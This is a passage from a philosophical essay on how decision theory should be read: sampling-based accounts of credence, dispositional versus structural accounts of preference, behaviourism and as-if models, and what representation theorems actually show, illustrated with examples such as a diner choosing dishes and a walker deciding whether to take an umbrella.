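More flexible strategies don't change the result much. A person could stop early when her first few samples agree and continue when they conflict, but the best version of that strategy still uses very few samples on average.

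The argument assumes that there is always another decision to move on to. The house buyer won't have 600 houses to choose between this hour, and avoiding a wrong choice matters far more to her than saving a few seconds' thought. Vul and colleagues also assume that each sample comes from the right distribution. If the samples come from a short Markov chain that is still near its starting point, a person who takes only one will be biased toward her anchor. Their theory implies that people should draw more samples when more is at stake, and Icard reports that the group found this pattern across several decades of experiments on probability matching.

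### What the brain adds

Neurons fire irregularly, and in the dispositional model this irregularity has a function. The rival view is that firing rates directly encode probabilities, much as they encode the direction of a movement.

One experiment seems to favour direct encoding. Tianming Yang and Michael Shadlen showed monkeys a series of shapes, each of which was evidence about whether looking left or right would bring a reward. The firing rates of some neurons rose and fell with the logarithm of the odds between the two directions. Icard replies that these neurons could belong to a sampling system. In a Boltzmann machine, the total input to a unit is the logarithm of the odds that it will be on. The sink's input of 1.1 to the stove, for example, is the logarithm of odds of 3 to 1, which is why the stove comes on 75% of the time. The recorded neurons might be summarising the results of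 sampling elsewhere in the brain. The experiment is therefore compatible with sampling but isn't evidence for it.

Vision provides more positive support. If each eye is shown a different picture, you usually see one for a while, then the other, and occasionally a mixture. Samuel Gershman, Vul and Tenenbaum modelled this as a Markov chain moving between two likely interpretations. Their model reproduced the characteristic spread of times between switches, which earlier theories could match only by adding an assumption specifically to fit it. Vision is unusually informative because the experimenter can track a series of apparent samples while the pictures stay the same.

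Sampling can also explain why readers have trouble with "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped." The sentence is grammatical and means that the woman who was brought the sandwich tripped. Roger Levy and colleagues modelled a reader who keeps a few possible interpretations in mind and resamples them as each word arrives. The correct interpretation looks unlikely at first, so the reader has often lost it before reaching "tripped" and has to start again.

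Despite these findings, *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) reports that there is still no consensus on how neural activity represents uncertain beliefs. Rahnev (2019), in *The Bayesian brain*, goes further and finds no evidence that brains are literally Bayesian machines. That would not refute Icard, whose view requires people's tendencies to respond to evidence but does not require them to follow Bayes' rule at every step. Meanwhile, researchers who study sampling have widened their claims. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, propose that the brain uses randomness to explore alternative hypotheses, and that much of what psychologists treat as error is therefore part of how thinking works.

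### Where the view is vulnerable

Most of the difficulties Icard lists arise because nobody can observe a person's mental model directly. A psychologist has to guess the model, the sampling method and the number of samples from the answers people give. Perfect sampling is often impractical, so the mind would have to use a method that takes less computation, and each such method has its own biases. With so many methods to choose from, a researcher may be able to fit almost any data. The best protection against this is to fix the method on one task and then test it on another.

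Some biases also make it unclear whether the samples reflect what a person believes. A hiker who meets a snake thinks at once that it may be poisonous, even if she knows that poisonous snakes are rare there. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making*, Lieder, Ming Hsu and Griffiths proposed that the mind deliberately oversamples extreme outcomes, and defended this as a sensible use of limited time. By their estimate, a driver tempted to send a text message would have to imagine 700 million journeys, sampled at their true frequencies, to have an even chance of thinking of a disaster. A method that favours extreme outcomes would almost certainly produce a disaster in a single sample.

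If the hiker's credence is her tendency to sample, it is hard to say what she is oversampling relative to. Icard's tentative answer is that she really does have a high credence that the snake is poisonous. This credence guides her action, since she jumps back, even though she would give a low probability on reflection. The answer is consistent, but it means she can be wrong about her own credences even when she thinks carefully. It also makes her credence depend on how bad the outcome would be, whereas decision theory keeps credence and utility separate. And some imaginings seem not to count as samples, since the hiker could keep picturing the snake reciting Shakespeare without acting as if it might speak. Icard leaves open how to distinguish genuine samples from idle images.

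A die with five red sides and one green raises a different problem. Anyone asked to guess the next roll will say red, but a person who drew one sample would say green one time in six, and a person who drew three would still say green about 7% of the time. Icard accepts that people don't sample here, because the answer is too obvious. He also accepts that they don't sample when they remember what they said last time, or when they rely on experts, as most people do if they believe that P and NP are different. He expects sampling on problems that are fairly hard but not too hard, about which a person has a rich mental model. He admits that this is vague, and until someone makes it more precise, a defender can excuse any failed prediction by saying that the problem was too easy or too hard. Even with the die, people who have to guess a whole series of rolls sometimes guess each color about as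 often as it comes up.

Philosophers may also object that tendencies hidden from a person are not really *her* credences. Icard answers that the older theories have the same feature. Savage derived credences from preferences, and a person may be just as unable to report those credences.

A deeper worry is that people are supposed to be able to get their credences wrong. A philosopher who argues that credences ought to be coherent assumes that they might not be, but the tendencies of a mental model obey the axioms automatically. Icard responds by criticizing how the person samples instead. Someone who thinks "-ing" words outnumber words with "n" as the second-to-last letter has used a generally useful method on a question it doesn't suit. We can still ask which model she should have used, how many samples she should have drawn and how much bias she should have accepted. These are good questions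 and suit creatures with limited time better than a demand for perfect coherence does, but they replace the old question about credences instead of answering it.

### From credences to preferences

Icard's theory is about credences. Aronowitz extends it to preferences, a modification she presents as her own. She keeps the mathematics of Howes and colleagues' noisy-calculation model but interprets it differently. They take the diner to have a fixed ranking of the dishes that she perceives only noisily, whereas on Aronowitz's dispositional reading the diner's preference is her tendency to come up with one ranking or another when she compares the dishes.

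Suppose that when the menu has only aubergine and Xi'an noodles, the diner favours aubergine in 55% of her comparisons, but that once Lanzhou noodles are added, she favours the Xi'an noodles over aubergine in 60%. A defender of the structural model has to say which dish she really prefers. On the dispositional model, these tendencies are her preference, and they depend partly on the menu. Aronowitz takes the Galton box to show that in some cases the samples are real and the distribution behind them is an abstraction.

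The advantage of this reading over the structural model is that the diner's choices always reflect her preferences, because she has no hidden ranking that they could contradict. The drawback is that she can no longer claim to be consistent. The independence of irrelevant alternatives applies to rankings, and Aronowitz suggests that it may be a category mistake to apply it to a tendency. Even if someone worked out a single ranking from the diner's tendencies, it need not match the structural model's, because her tendencies include any bias in how she samples.

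The extension to preferences is also less secure than the original claim about beliefs. When the walker imagines rainy days, we can compare her samples with real days and ask whether her credence is accurate. We can't check the diner's liking for noodles in this way unless her values are already settled, and the dispositional model leaves settled values out. Icard's evidence from cakes and UN membership depends on comparing people's answers with the facts, so it gives little direct support to the claim about preferences. Some economists also treat preferences as dispositions, but they mean dispositions to choose and make no claim about sampling in the mind.

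## The view that the model only summarises choices

Icard and Howes disagree about what lies behind a choice, but both look for it inside the chooser. Many economists think that preferences and credences only summarise choices. On their view, the walker prefers taking her umbrella if she takes it, or would take it given the choice. Her credence of 0.6 in rain is a convenient description of a pattern in many such choices, not a quantity in her head. Philosophers call this view behaviourism about preference. Mentalists hold instead that preferences, credences and utilities are states of mind that help to cause choices.

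### Ramsey's arsenic and Friedman's billiard player

Ramsey explained belief in terms of action rather than feeling, because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. He meant how someone would act, even if the occasion never comes, just as arsenic is poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it. But he also called the degree of a belief one of its causal properties, so he still thought that something inside the believer caused the action.

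Savage defined a person's judgements of probability by her choices. She considers rain more probable than snow if she would rather stake a prize on rain than the same prize on snow. He wanted her decisions, not her answers to questions about her feelings, to settle what she prefers, at least in principle. The economist Paul Samuelson had already tried, in 1938, to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without mentioning utility. Guala explains in *Preferences* that Samuelson needed to assume only that a shopper who picks one batch of goods over another does not also pick the second over the first.

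In 1948 Savage and the economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of this way of using the theory. An expert billiard player doesn't work out her shots with formulas, but a physicist can predict them by assuming that she does. Friedman and Savage likewise claimed only that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility" (quoted in Moscati 2023, *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*). On this view, if the predictions are right, it doesn't matter what people say about their own thinking or what psychologists find out about it.

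This position is more modest than behaviourism. A behaviourist holds that utility is only a pattern in choices, while someone who models people "as if" they maximised utility can leave open whether it is anything more. Moscati thinks that even the theories psychologists designed to be more realistic are "as if" models. Cumulative prospect theory, for example, replaces probabilities with decision weights, so a person might treat a 0.5 chance as if it were 0.25. It also handles gains and losses separately and adds up probabilities in order of outcome. Someone who finds expected utility too hard to calculate could not do these calculations either. Moscati keeps the psychological vocabulary but doesn't take it to describe real mental processes, and suggests calling this view "as-if mentalism".

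The billiard player example makes the defence look stronger than it is. She has played thousands of shots and seen where each ball went, so we would expect her play to fit the formulas. Someone choosing a pension may do it once and learn the result thirty years later. A theorist who knows nothing about how people make such choices has little reason to expect the "as if" model to keep working when circumstances change.

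### What "you ought to maximise" means

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing how people choose, but that the behaviouristic one is still needed to say how they ought to choose.

The advice to maximise expected utility is easier to defend if utilities only summarise choices, even though advice is usually addressed to someone with a mind. Suppose we could measure how strongly a woman desires money, and found that nothing, £40 and £100 scored 0, 4 and 10. She takes a certain £40 over a coin flip for £100, although the flip scores 5 on average. All her other choices are just as cautious, and together they satisfy the axioms. A behaviourist works out her utilities from those choices, gives £40 more than half the utility of £100, and concludes that she maximises expected utility. A mentalist who equates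 utility with strength of desire has to say that she doesn't, and then has to explain what is wrong with being cautious. The money pump argument can't show that anything is wrong, because her preferences are coherent.

The behaviourist avoids this problem by taking "you ought to maximise expected utility" to mean only that your preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object that the representation theorem then adds nothing, because the conclusion drawn from it repeats the assumption that preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. They also imagine a man, Jones, who wants above all to drink the glass of malt whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. By the behaviourist's standard, he has done nothing wrong as long as his behaviour fits that of some possible puritan.

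### Coffee one day, tea the next

Mentalists often argue that only their reading lets decision theory explain anything. If "she prefers coffee" just means that she chooses it, her preference can't explain why she chooses it. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, replies that even people who want everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and desires should read preferences behaviourally.

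Thoma drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are available each day. Her flatmate can easily explain that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. A decision theorist who lists the outcomes as "coffee" and "tea" finds a contradiction. Thoma isn't indifferent between them, because on each day she would have looked for the drink she chose if her flatmate had mislaid it. To remove the contradiction, the theorist has to describe the outcomes in much more detail, including the caffeine, the meeting, how late Thoma is running, whether this is the last tea bag, and whether she wants to impress a tea drinker who is present.

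The theorist's preferences are therefore between long, detailed descriptions, while the flatmate's explanation uses simple, general desires. Thoma argues that the detailed preferences explain very little by themselves. If you ask a child why she swapped one picture card for another and she answers "because I preferred it", she hasn't told you what you wanted to know, such as whether the card was prettier or completed a set. A theorist can look for such desires in a pattern of detailed preferences, but can find them just as well in the pattern of choices.

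Thoma also doubts that people usually have these detailed preferences in mind. On an ordinary morning she thinks of coffee and makes some. She never forms an attitude to drinking coffee on a day when she has no meeting, has enough milk left, and will leave the house five minutes later than if she had made tea. Yet she acts for a reason, and she would have stopped herself if she had had a meeting. A mentalist might say that she weighed everything up unconsciously. Thoma replies that the weighing could have led straight to a choice, without first producing an overall preference.

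This is a convincing argument against treating every preference in an economist's model as a separate mental state. But it does not show that credences and desires in general are only summaries of choices, and Thoma accepts that simple desires are real and explain what people do.

Her method works for the two mornings because something differed between them. If she had chosen differently on two mornings that seemed identical to her, adding detail would not help. A behaviourist could then say that her preference is a tendency to choose coffee, perhaps 70% of the time. But the usual axioms apply to rankings, so the behaviourist would need new ones for percentages.

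### One disposition, many mechanisms

Guala thinks that preferences can't simply be choices, because choices also depend on beliefs. For example, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli tonight. Vincent likes it best, but Tony would rather go to Pizza Vesuvio and thinks it is closed. They make the same choice despite having different preferences. An economist could work out Tony's preference if she knew his beliefs, or his beliefs if she knew his preference, but she couldn't work out either from his choice alone. Thoma partly concedes this point, since she accepts that a theorist must describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs about them.

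Guala concludes that preferences are dispositions to choose in certain ways, given certain beliefs. A disposition can have different causes on different occasions. Suppose Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. He had the same preference each time, even though he refused first because his stomach turned, then because he remembered the illness and decided against it, and finally out of habit.

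The causes need not even be psychological. Guala imagines someone choosing among three cars by comparing them two at a time and picking whichever is better on more features.

| Feature | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

Car X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. A buyer who prefers whichever car is better on more features therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If the three members of a hiring committee rank three candidates the way these features rank the cars, and vote on two candidates at a time, the committee's preferences are circular too, though each member's ranking is consistent. Helping the buyer weigh the features might make her preferences transitive, but making the committee's transitive would require changing the voting rules.

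Economists also apply the theory to households, and biologists have found that hermit crabs given electric shocks are slower to leave a good shell than a poor one. Guala doubts that one psychological theory could cover all these cases. Some philosophers would call the crab's disposition a mental state because it plays the same role as a desire. Guala thinks this dispute is partly about words.

Guala's view is easy to confuse with the dispositional model of Icard and Aronowitz, but he says nothing about sampling. He would call the diner's disposition to order noodles a preference whether it came from sampling, a noisy reading of a fixed ranking, or something else.

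### Credences that don't add up

Savage's theorem is supposed to recover a person's credences from her preferences. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, shows that the same preferences also fit credences that break the axioms of probability, if we change the rule that combines credences with utilities. For example, we could multiply each of the walker's credences by nine and add one.

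| | Ordinary credence | Altered credence |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| No rain | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Rain or no rain | 1 | 10 |

This is more than a change of scale, because the altered credences in rain and in no rain add up to 11, while her altered credence that one or the other will happen is 10. The rule changes too. It now multiplies each outcome's utility by the altered credence, subtracts the utility once, and adds the results. Taking the umbrella scores (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45, and leaving it scores (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36.

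The expected utilities were 5 and 4, and the new scores are nine times as large. The same is true of every other act, so the two methods always give the same answer about what she should do. The theorem picks out a single set of credences only if we already assume that she maximises expected utility.

A behaviourist can accept both sets as summaries of the same choices, but a mentalist seems to need a reason for saying that the walker's real credence is 0.6 and not 6.4. Zynda suggests that only what all such representations share is real, so the order of her credences is real but their sizes are not. On this view, she can think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about whether she thinks it *much* more likely.

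Meacham and Weisberg think this view gives up too much. You would quickly choose to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The obvious explanation is that your credences are far apart in the first case and close together in the second. The accounts in the previous two sections also require differences in credence, since a sampler that produces rain 60% of the time differs from one that produces it 90% of the time.

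### Why a good description may still be false

A representation theorem gives us only a description. Meacham and Weisberg point out that a cash machine can likewise be described as a bank clerk who never tires, although there is no clerk inside it. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes keeps all his preferences but acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty. Because his preferences are unchanged, the theorem would assign him the same credences as before, which would now be wrong.

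A behaviourist will answer that this story makes no sense, because Holmes's credences are nothing more than what his preferences show. Meacham and Weisberg ask whether this is an empirical claim about people or a definition. If it is an empirical claim, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295, and their answers to Allais's problem violate the axioms. Saying that people *approximately* maximise expected utility doesn't help much, since other theories at the same level of detail predict their choices better.

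If credences are defined as the probabilities that represent a person's preferences, then most people have none, because their preferences don't satisfy the axioms. Anyone who does have credences automatically maximises expected utility, so there is no point in telling her to. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to start from the ordinary idea of confidence and let psychologists find out how it works.

These objections are decisive against any attempt to derive a complete account of belief from a theorem. They are much weaker against an economist who wants a compact way to predict what shoppers buy and doesn't claim to describe their beliefs.

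### When two descriptions say the same thing

Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, offers mentalists a better answer to Zynda. Elliott holds that credences are real and help to cause preferences, but that no particular numbers are built into them. Length is similar. If you lay a 2-metre plank end to end with a 3-metre plank, they stretch 5 metres. You could instead record every length of m metres as 10ᵐ. The planks would then measure 100 and 1,000, and you would multiply instead of adding to get their joint length of 100,000, but the planks themselves would be the same.

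Roughly, Elliott counts two combinations of credences, utilities and a rule as describing the same mind when we can translate each part separately, the same number always gets the same translation, and the translated parts lead to the same preferences. It must also remain possible to combine any credences with any utilities. Zynda's example meets these conditions, because a credence of 0.6 always becomes 6.4 and the utilities don't change. The walker's credence is both 0.6 and 6.4, much as a plank's length can be both 2 and 100 on different scales.

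Other representations fit every choice but fail the test. Suppose the walker's credence in rain is only 0.5, but the value she places on an outcome depends on the weather. Being dry with an umbrella is worth 6 to her in the rain and 4 otherwise, and being dry with her hands free is worth 8 on a dry day. Taking the umbrella scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 and leaving it scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, just as before. But the old utility of 5 is now 6 in the rain and 4 otherwise, so no translation of the kind Elliott requires will work. He concludes that this is a different mind with the same preferences, whereas a behaviourist would see no difference.

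Elliott's test concerns credences and utilities, but it also bears on two models that differ only in which part they label "preference". Suppose one theorist accepts the structural model of the diner, and a second agrees about her ranking, the noise and the resulting tendency, but uses the word "preference" for the tendency. Every part of one model then translates into the same part of the other. By Elliott's standard, the two theorists describe the same mind in different words.

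They disagree about her psychology only if the second theorist denies that a ranking lies behind the tendency. Elliott discusses a similar case, in which a richer theory splits what expected utility theory calls a credence into two parts, a credence and an attitude to risk. On one reading, each pair is one of many specific ways of having the original credence. Likewise, the diner might favour aubergine in 55% of her comparisons because she ranks it first and her errors are unbiased, or because she ranks the noodles first and her errors are biased towards the aubergine. A structural theorist thinks that one of these explanations is true, while someone who rejects the ranking thinks that neither is.

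Even if the theorists disagree only about the word "preference", their disagreement can affect how they judge the diner. The independence of irrelevant alternatives is a rule about preferences, so they have to agree on what "her preference" means before they can say whether she has broken the rule.

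## How the two readings differ and whether anything can decide between them

Two theorists can agree about everything that happens when the diner reads the menu and differ only in whether they use "preference" for her underlying ranking or for her tendency to sample. Aronowitz argues that this difference in labelling changes how rational the diner is judged to be, and that it is hard even to imagine what could show which theorist is right.

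Aronowitz calls this the individuation problem, because the theorists divide one agent into parts in different ways. It threatens a kind of research that she calls approximate rationality, which uses an ideal model both to explain what people do and to assess how well they do it. These researchers need to say in what respects people are rational, and the two theorists give different answers. She published the argument in 2023 in the third volume of *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of Mind*, and nobody seems to have published a reply.

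### One model with the label in two places

As Aronowitz presents the noisy-calculation model of Howes and colleagues, the agent draws noisy readings from her own ranking of the options. The mathematics is the same whether "preference" refers to that ranking or to her tendency to choose each option. How often she orders each dish from a given menu doesn't depend on the label, so nobody could tell which label was right by observing what she orders.

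The readings also differ about why the agent can't see her own ranking. On the structural reading, a barrier separates the ranking from the part of her that decides, which has to infer the ranking as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms. This part resembles the inner rational agent that Infante and colleagues criticise in economics. On the dispositional reading there is no barrier, because the ranking is only implicit in the way she samples.

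Aronowitz judges both agents by three forms of rationality, all of which the ideal agent has.

| | Ideal agent | Structural agent | Dispositional agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences satisfy IIA | Yes | Yes | No |
| She decides as well as possible with the information that reaches her decision process | Yes | Yes | No |
| Her choices always reflect her preferences | Yes | No | Yes |

The structural agent may rank aubergine first and still order noodles because of a misleading reading. If she wonders after lunch whether she ordered the wrong dish, the structural theorist will say she may have, while the dispositional theorist will say her order reflected her preference, whichever dish it was.

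Some of these verdicts are more secure than others. Aronowitz thinks it may be a category mistake to apply IIA to a tendency, but we can restate the rule so that it does apply. Suppose we require that an agent who favours A over B in more than half of her comparisons on a small menu does not favour B over A in more than half on a larger one. A diner who favours aubergine 55% of the time on the short menu and Xi'an noodles 60% of the time on the long one breaks this rule. Since the restated rule applies to tendencies, the "No" in the first row stands.

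The "No" in the second row is harder to defend. Aronowitz reasons that an observer could extract the ranking implicit in the dispositional agent's sampling and then give the consistent answers she would reach after infinitely many samples. But an observer who could see past the structural agent's barrier would also do better than she does. Aronowitz doesn't count this against the structural agent, because she can't see past the barrier herself. The dispositional agent can't take infinitely many samples either. If each observer has only the few samples that the agent has, neither can improve on her choices. A dispositional theorist could therefore reject the "No", perhaps by arguing, as Vul and colleagues do, that stopping after a few samples is often the best use of a person's time.

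The dispositional agent gets a "Yes" in the last row whichever dish she chooses. If her preference is a tendency to favour aubergine 55% of the time, an order of aubergine reflects it and so does an order of noodles. She could go wrong only after choosing, for instance by pointing at the wrong line of the menu. A structural agent can fail earlier, by choosing a dish she doesn't prefer, so ordering the one she prefers counts as a success.

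### What the ideal theory leaves open

Aronowitz argues that decision theory doesn't specify what kind of thing a preference is, so we can't check which reading matches it. On this view, the ideal agent has no inner workings, because theorists invented it to set standards for choice and it has only the features that this purpose requires. There is no fact about how many parts it has, or whether it stores its utilities as numbers or symbols.

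To support this, she examines philosophers' arguments for what an ideal agent must be like. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in both rain and no rain loses the same amount to a Dutch book whether they stored the two credences or sampled a few imagined days for each bet. The argument counts equally against any inner process that leads them to accept both bets.

An example from the philosopher James Joyce looks more like an argument about what is in the head. An urn holds coins with every possible bias, and you know nothing about how common each bias is. You draw one coin and take an ordinary coin from your pocket. A credence of 0.5 in heads seems reasonable for both, but you have very different evidence about them. Joyce concludes that a good theory should represent your opinions about the two coins differently, and that any precise set of credences about the urn would imply you have evidence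 that you don't.

Aronowitz replies that for an ideal agent, a difference in how informative two opinions are must make a difference to what the agent could do. Suppose each coin lands heads ten times in a row. If you were certain that the ordinary coin was fair, you would still give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. If you started by treating every bias of the urn coin as equally likely, you would now give heads a probability of 11/12. Joyce thinks that even this starting point assumes too much. But on Aronowitz's view, any replacement he proposes can be less informative only if someone who held it could, in principle, act differently.

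She also contrasts the ideal agent with people, who may act from causes that are not reasons. A person may open the fridge out of habit, so a psychologist can ask what caused the act as well as what reason the person had for it. The ideal agent acts only for reasons, so there are no further causes to look for.

This account of the ideal agent suits some versions of decision theory better than others. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, notes that behaviouristic theorists treat the agent as a black box and ask only that its choices fit together, which lets them apply the theory to animals whose minds may be very unlike ours. Mentalists think that rationality consists of rules about mental states, such as the rule that someone who has decided to go to Paris ought to work out how to get there. A mentalist could therefore say that the ideal agent does have inner workings. Aronowitz's conclusion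 still holds for mentalists, but her argument for it doesn't. It holds because the rule about Paris doesn't specify what form a decision must take in the mind, and a rule about preferences needn't specify whether a preference is a ranking or a tendency.

Her comparison with computers suggests where the conclusion might stop holding. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and an abacus machine is one that adds and removes counters. They can compute exactly the same functions, so if we care only about what an ideal computer can compute, there is no point in asking which of the two it really is. But the inner workings matter once we count time. A machine that can follow many lines of calculation at once computes the same functions as an ordinary Turing machine, but it can find the right setting of twenty switches in about twenty steps, while the ordinary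 machine may have to try over a million combinations.

Perhaps, then, we could decide between the two readings by comparing how much memory and computation each requires. A mind could easily store a ranking of thirty dishes, which is just a list of thirty names. A credence for every possible room with forty objects would take over a trillion numbers, so it is much more plausible that people only tend to imagine some rooms more often than others. This comparison helps if one theorist believes in a stored ranking or distribution and the other doesn't. If they differ only in their labels, they are describing the same steps, which require the same memory and computation.

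### Should we prefer the more rational agent?

Aronowitz argues that we can't tell which agent is closer to the ideal just by counting virtues, even though the structural agent has two of those in the table and the dispositional agent has one. Consistent preferences and choices that match preferences are different kinds of consistency, and any exact weights for the two would be arbitrary.

She adds that even if we could measure the distance, we shouldn't use it to choose between theories. A small difference in rationality is a weak reason to prefer one theory, and although a large difference would matter more, relying on it would mean assuming that people are rational, which is one of the things researchers are trying to find out. Some psychologists defend the preference for rational explanations by saying that a theory hasn't explained a behaviour until it has shown why the behaviour is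 rational. Aronowitz thinks this defence fails because researchers also disagree about *which* behaviours are rational, and a rule that favours rational explanations would prejudge those cases.

There is some tension between this objection and her reasons for studying approximate rationality. One reason, which she draws from Davidson and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that we may be able to find beliefs and desires in people only if we interpret their behaviour as mostly making sense. Someone who accepts this has to favour rational interpretations to some extent. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because both theorists make sense of the diner, the structural theorist by attributing orderly preferences to her and the dispositional theorist by interpreting her choices as matching her preferences.

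Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, defends a way of using optimal models that doesn't require believing that people are rational. A researcher works out the best behaviour for a given goal and environment, then identifies how people depart from it. She looks for a limit that would explain a departure, such as the effort that computing takes, and adds it to the model. She then works out the best behaviour again and examines the departures that remain. Each round is meant to provide evidence about how the mind works. In the psychologist John Anderson's earlier method, a researcher whose model didn't fit could revise the goal, the environment or the description of the behaviour, but had no guidance on what to do if these revisions failed.

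Fleig-Goldstein compares the newer method to research on gravity, in which astronomers learned from the differences between predicted and observed orbits. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they inferred that another planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. But the same reasoning led some to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by a planet they called Vulcan, which does not exist. Psychologists run the same risk, since a researcher who can always propose one more mental limit can make almost any behaviour look optimal. She needs separate evidence that the limit exists, much as the astronomers needed to see Neptune through a telescope.

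This answers the charge of bias well, but it doesn't help us decide between the structural and dispositional readings. Both predict the same choices, so any choice that departs from one also departs from the other.

### Evidence from the brain

Aronowitz accepts that brain research could count against the dispositional reading. If neuroscientists found a tidy ranking of the dishes in the diner's brain, explaining her orders by a tendency to sample would be needlessly complicated.

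She denies that failing to find one would count against the structural reading. A theorist can write the same preferences as a list of utilities, an ordered list of dishes or a set of comparisons between pairs. Decision theory doesn't favour any of these forms, so it gives us no reason to expect any of them in the brain. It also gives us no test for telling an explicit ranking from an implicit one. She argues that researchers will still need a separate theory of what makes something in a brain a preference, however much they learn about rational choice and about brains.

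I think she is right about the word "preference" but too pessimistic about whether there is a stable ranking.

Suppose neuroscientists found cells whose activity always matched the same ranking of the three dishes, whatever else was on the menu and whatever the diner then chose. Suppose also that disturbing these cells changed her choices just as a change in the ranking would. That would be good evidence of a stable ranking, even without a definition of explicit representation. If the activity at every stage instead shifted with the menu, the structural theorist would have to say that the ranking exists even though nothing in the brain consistently matches it.

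Neither finding would settle what to call a preference. The cells might track how filling each dish is, which affects what she orders but isn't the same as what she prefers. So evidence from the brain could help theorists who disagree about whether a ranking exists, but not theorists who agree that it exists and disagree about what to call it.

### Very consistent and very erratic people

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by asking which is simpler or explains more. Aronowitz thinks this works in two extreme cases.

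In one example, a diner orders so erratically that her choices show hardly any pattern. A structural theorist can still suppose that she has a stable ranking, but must add a barrier that hides almost all of it from the part of her that decides. That part then has so little information that random variation in what gets through largely determines what she orders. Aronowitz calls this the tiny agent model and finds it less explanatory than the original structural model. She takes this to favour the dispositional reading for very erratic people.

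In the other, a diner orders the same way on almost every occasion and from almost every menu. To explain this, a dispositional theorist must suppose that the diner draws an enormous number of samples each time. Aronowitz calls this the massive sampling model, and it explains very little that a settled ranking wouldn't explain more simply.

She places most people between these extremes, because they reverse their preferences in many kinds of decision but generally choose quite well. Psychologists disagree about how consistent people are, so it is hard to say which extreme people are nearer to. She concludes that only new standards, made for imperfect agents, could settle the dispute.

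The structural reading's advantage with consistent people matters less than it seems. If a diner favours aubergine over noodles in 99.9% of her comparisons on every menu, her tendency fixes a ranking that satisfies the restated version of IIA, so the two theorists judge her almost identically. They disagree much more about the erratic diner, whom the structural theorist credits with orderly preferences that have almost no effect on her life.

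People may also be consistent about some things and erratic about others. A household may reliably want cheaper electricity while its members choose snacks almost at random. A theorist could then use the structural reading for electricity and the dispositional one for snacks. Aronowitz thinks it would be somewhat unnatural to read an agent's credences one way and her utilities the other, because the two are so closely connected, but preferences about snacks and electricity tariffs are much less connected.

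### Judging the choices alone

A theorist can also assess people without deciding where their preferences are. Icard describes a "thin" conception of rationality, on which an agent is rational to the extent that her actions make things go well for her. The theorist supplies the standard for "going well", and the agent doesn't need to represent it. The structural and dispositional agents make the same choices, so they count as equally rational on this conception.

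This works for Wedell's gambles, where the standard can be money. For the diner, the obvious standard is how well she gets what she prefers, which brings back the original question. Icard lists other standards theorists have used, including pleasure and what is objectively good for a person. A theorist could ask how much the diner enjoyed each meal, but she might care more about trying something new. Under the thin conception, "how well do people choose?" has a clear answer once someone has picked a standard, but that answer doesn't show whether people choose what they prefer.

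### Credences, theories and memories

In the ideal model, values lead directly to decisions and evidence leads directly to credences. Aronowitz thinks a similar dispute can arise wherever noise comes between two parts that the ideal model joins, including in debates about people whose values change over their lives.

Suppose the walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6 over breakfast and at 0.4 by the front door, having learned nothing in between. A structural theorist can say that she has one coherent set of credences but misreads it. A dispositional theorist can say that her credence is a tendency to give various answers, and that this tendency depends partly on where she is.

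On Icard's view, the tendencies of a single mental model automatically obey the axioms of probability, so a dispositional agent can have coherent credences. Nothing similar guarantees that her tendencies to rank dishes will satisfy IIA, and this difference between credences and preferences affects the table of verdicts. Her credences become incoherent only if she samples differently for different questions and we follow Aronowitz in counting her sampling method as part of the tendency.

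Memory is Aronowitz's other main example. She describes an account by the psychologist Samuel Gershman, in which the mind stores traces of events and has to decode them later. Suppose someone asked about a birthday dinner remembers eight guests in June and nine in July. On Gershman's account, both answers could come from one stored trace, and we can ask whether she made the best guess the trace allowed. The psychologists Donna Rose Addis and Daniel Schacter hold instead that people construct a memory when they recall it. There may then be no stored record of the dinner to decode, only a lasting tendency to construct a memory with eight guests or one with nine.

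The two readings match less closely in the memory example than in the diner example. Aronowitz says it would take some work to express both accounts of memory in the same mathematics. Until someone does, they may make different predictions that an experiment could test. Memories can also be checked against outside evidence. A photograph can show how many guests there were, but not whether a person who remembered the wrong number was misreading a trace or constructing a scene.

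In some cases one reading is clearly more natural. Psychologists sometimes model learners as sampling from all the theories they could adopt. Even a system of four components allows 543 causal diagrams without loops, and it is easier to believe that a learner tends to come up with some of them than that she has all 543 in her head. The possible diagrams would also exist whether or not she thought of them. But a diner's liking for noodles can exist only in the diner, so the structural reading is more tempting for preferences.

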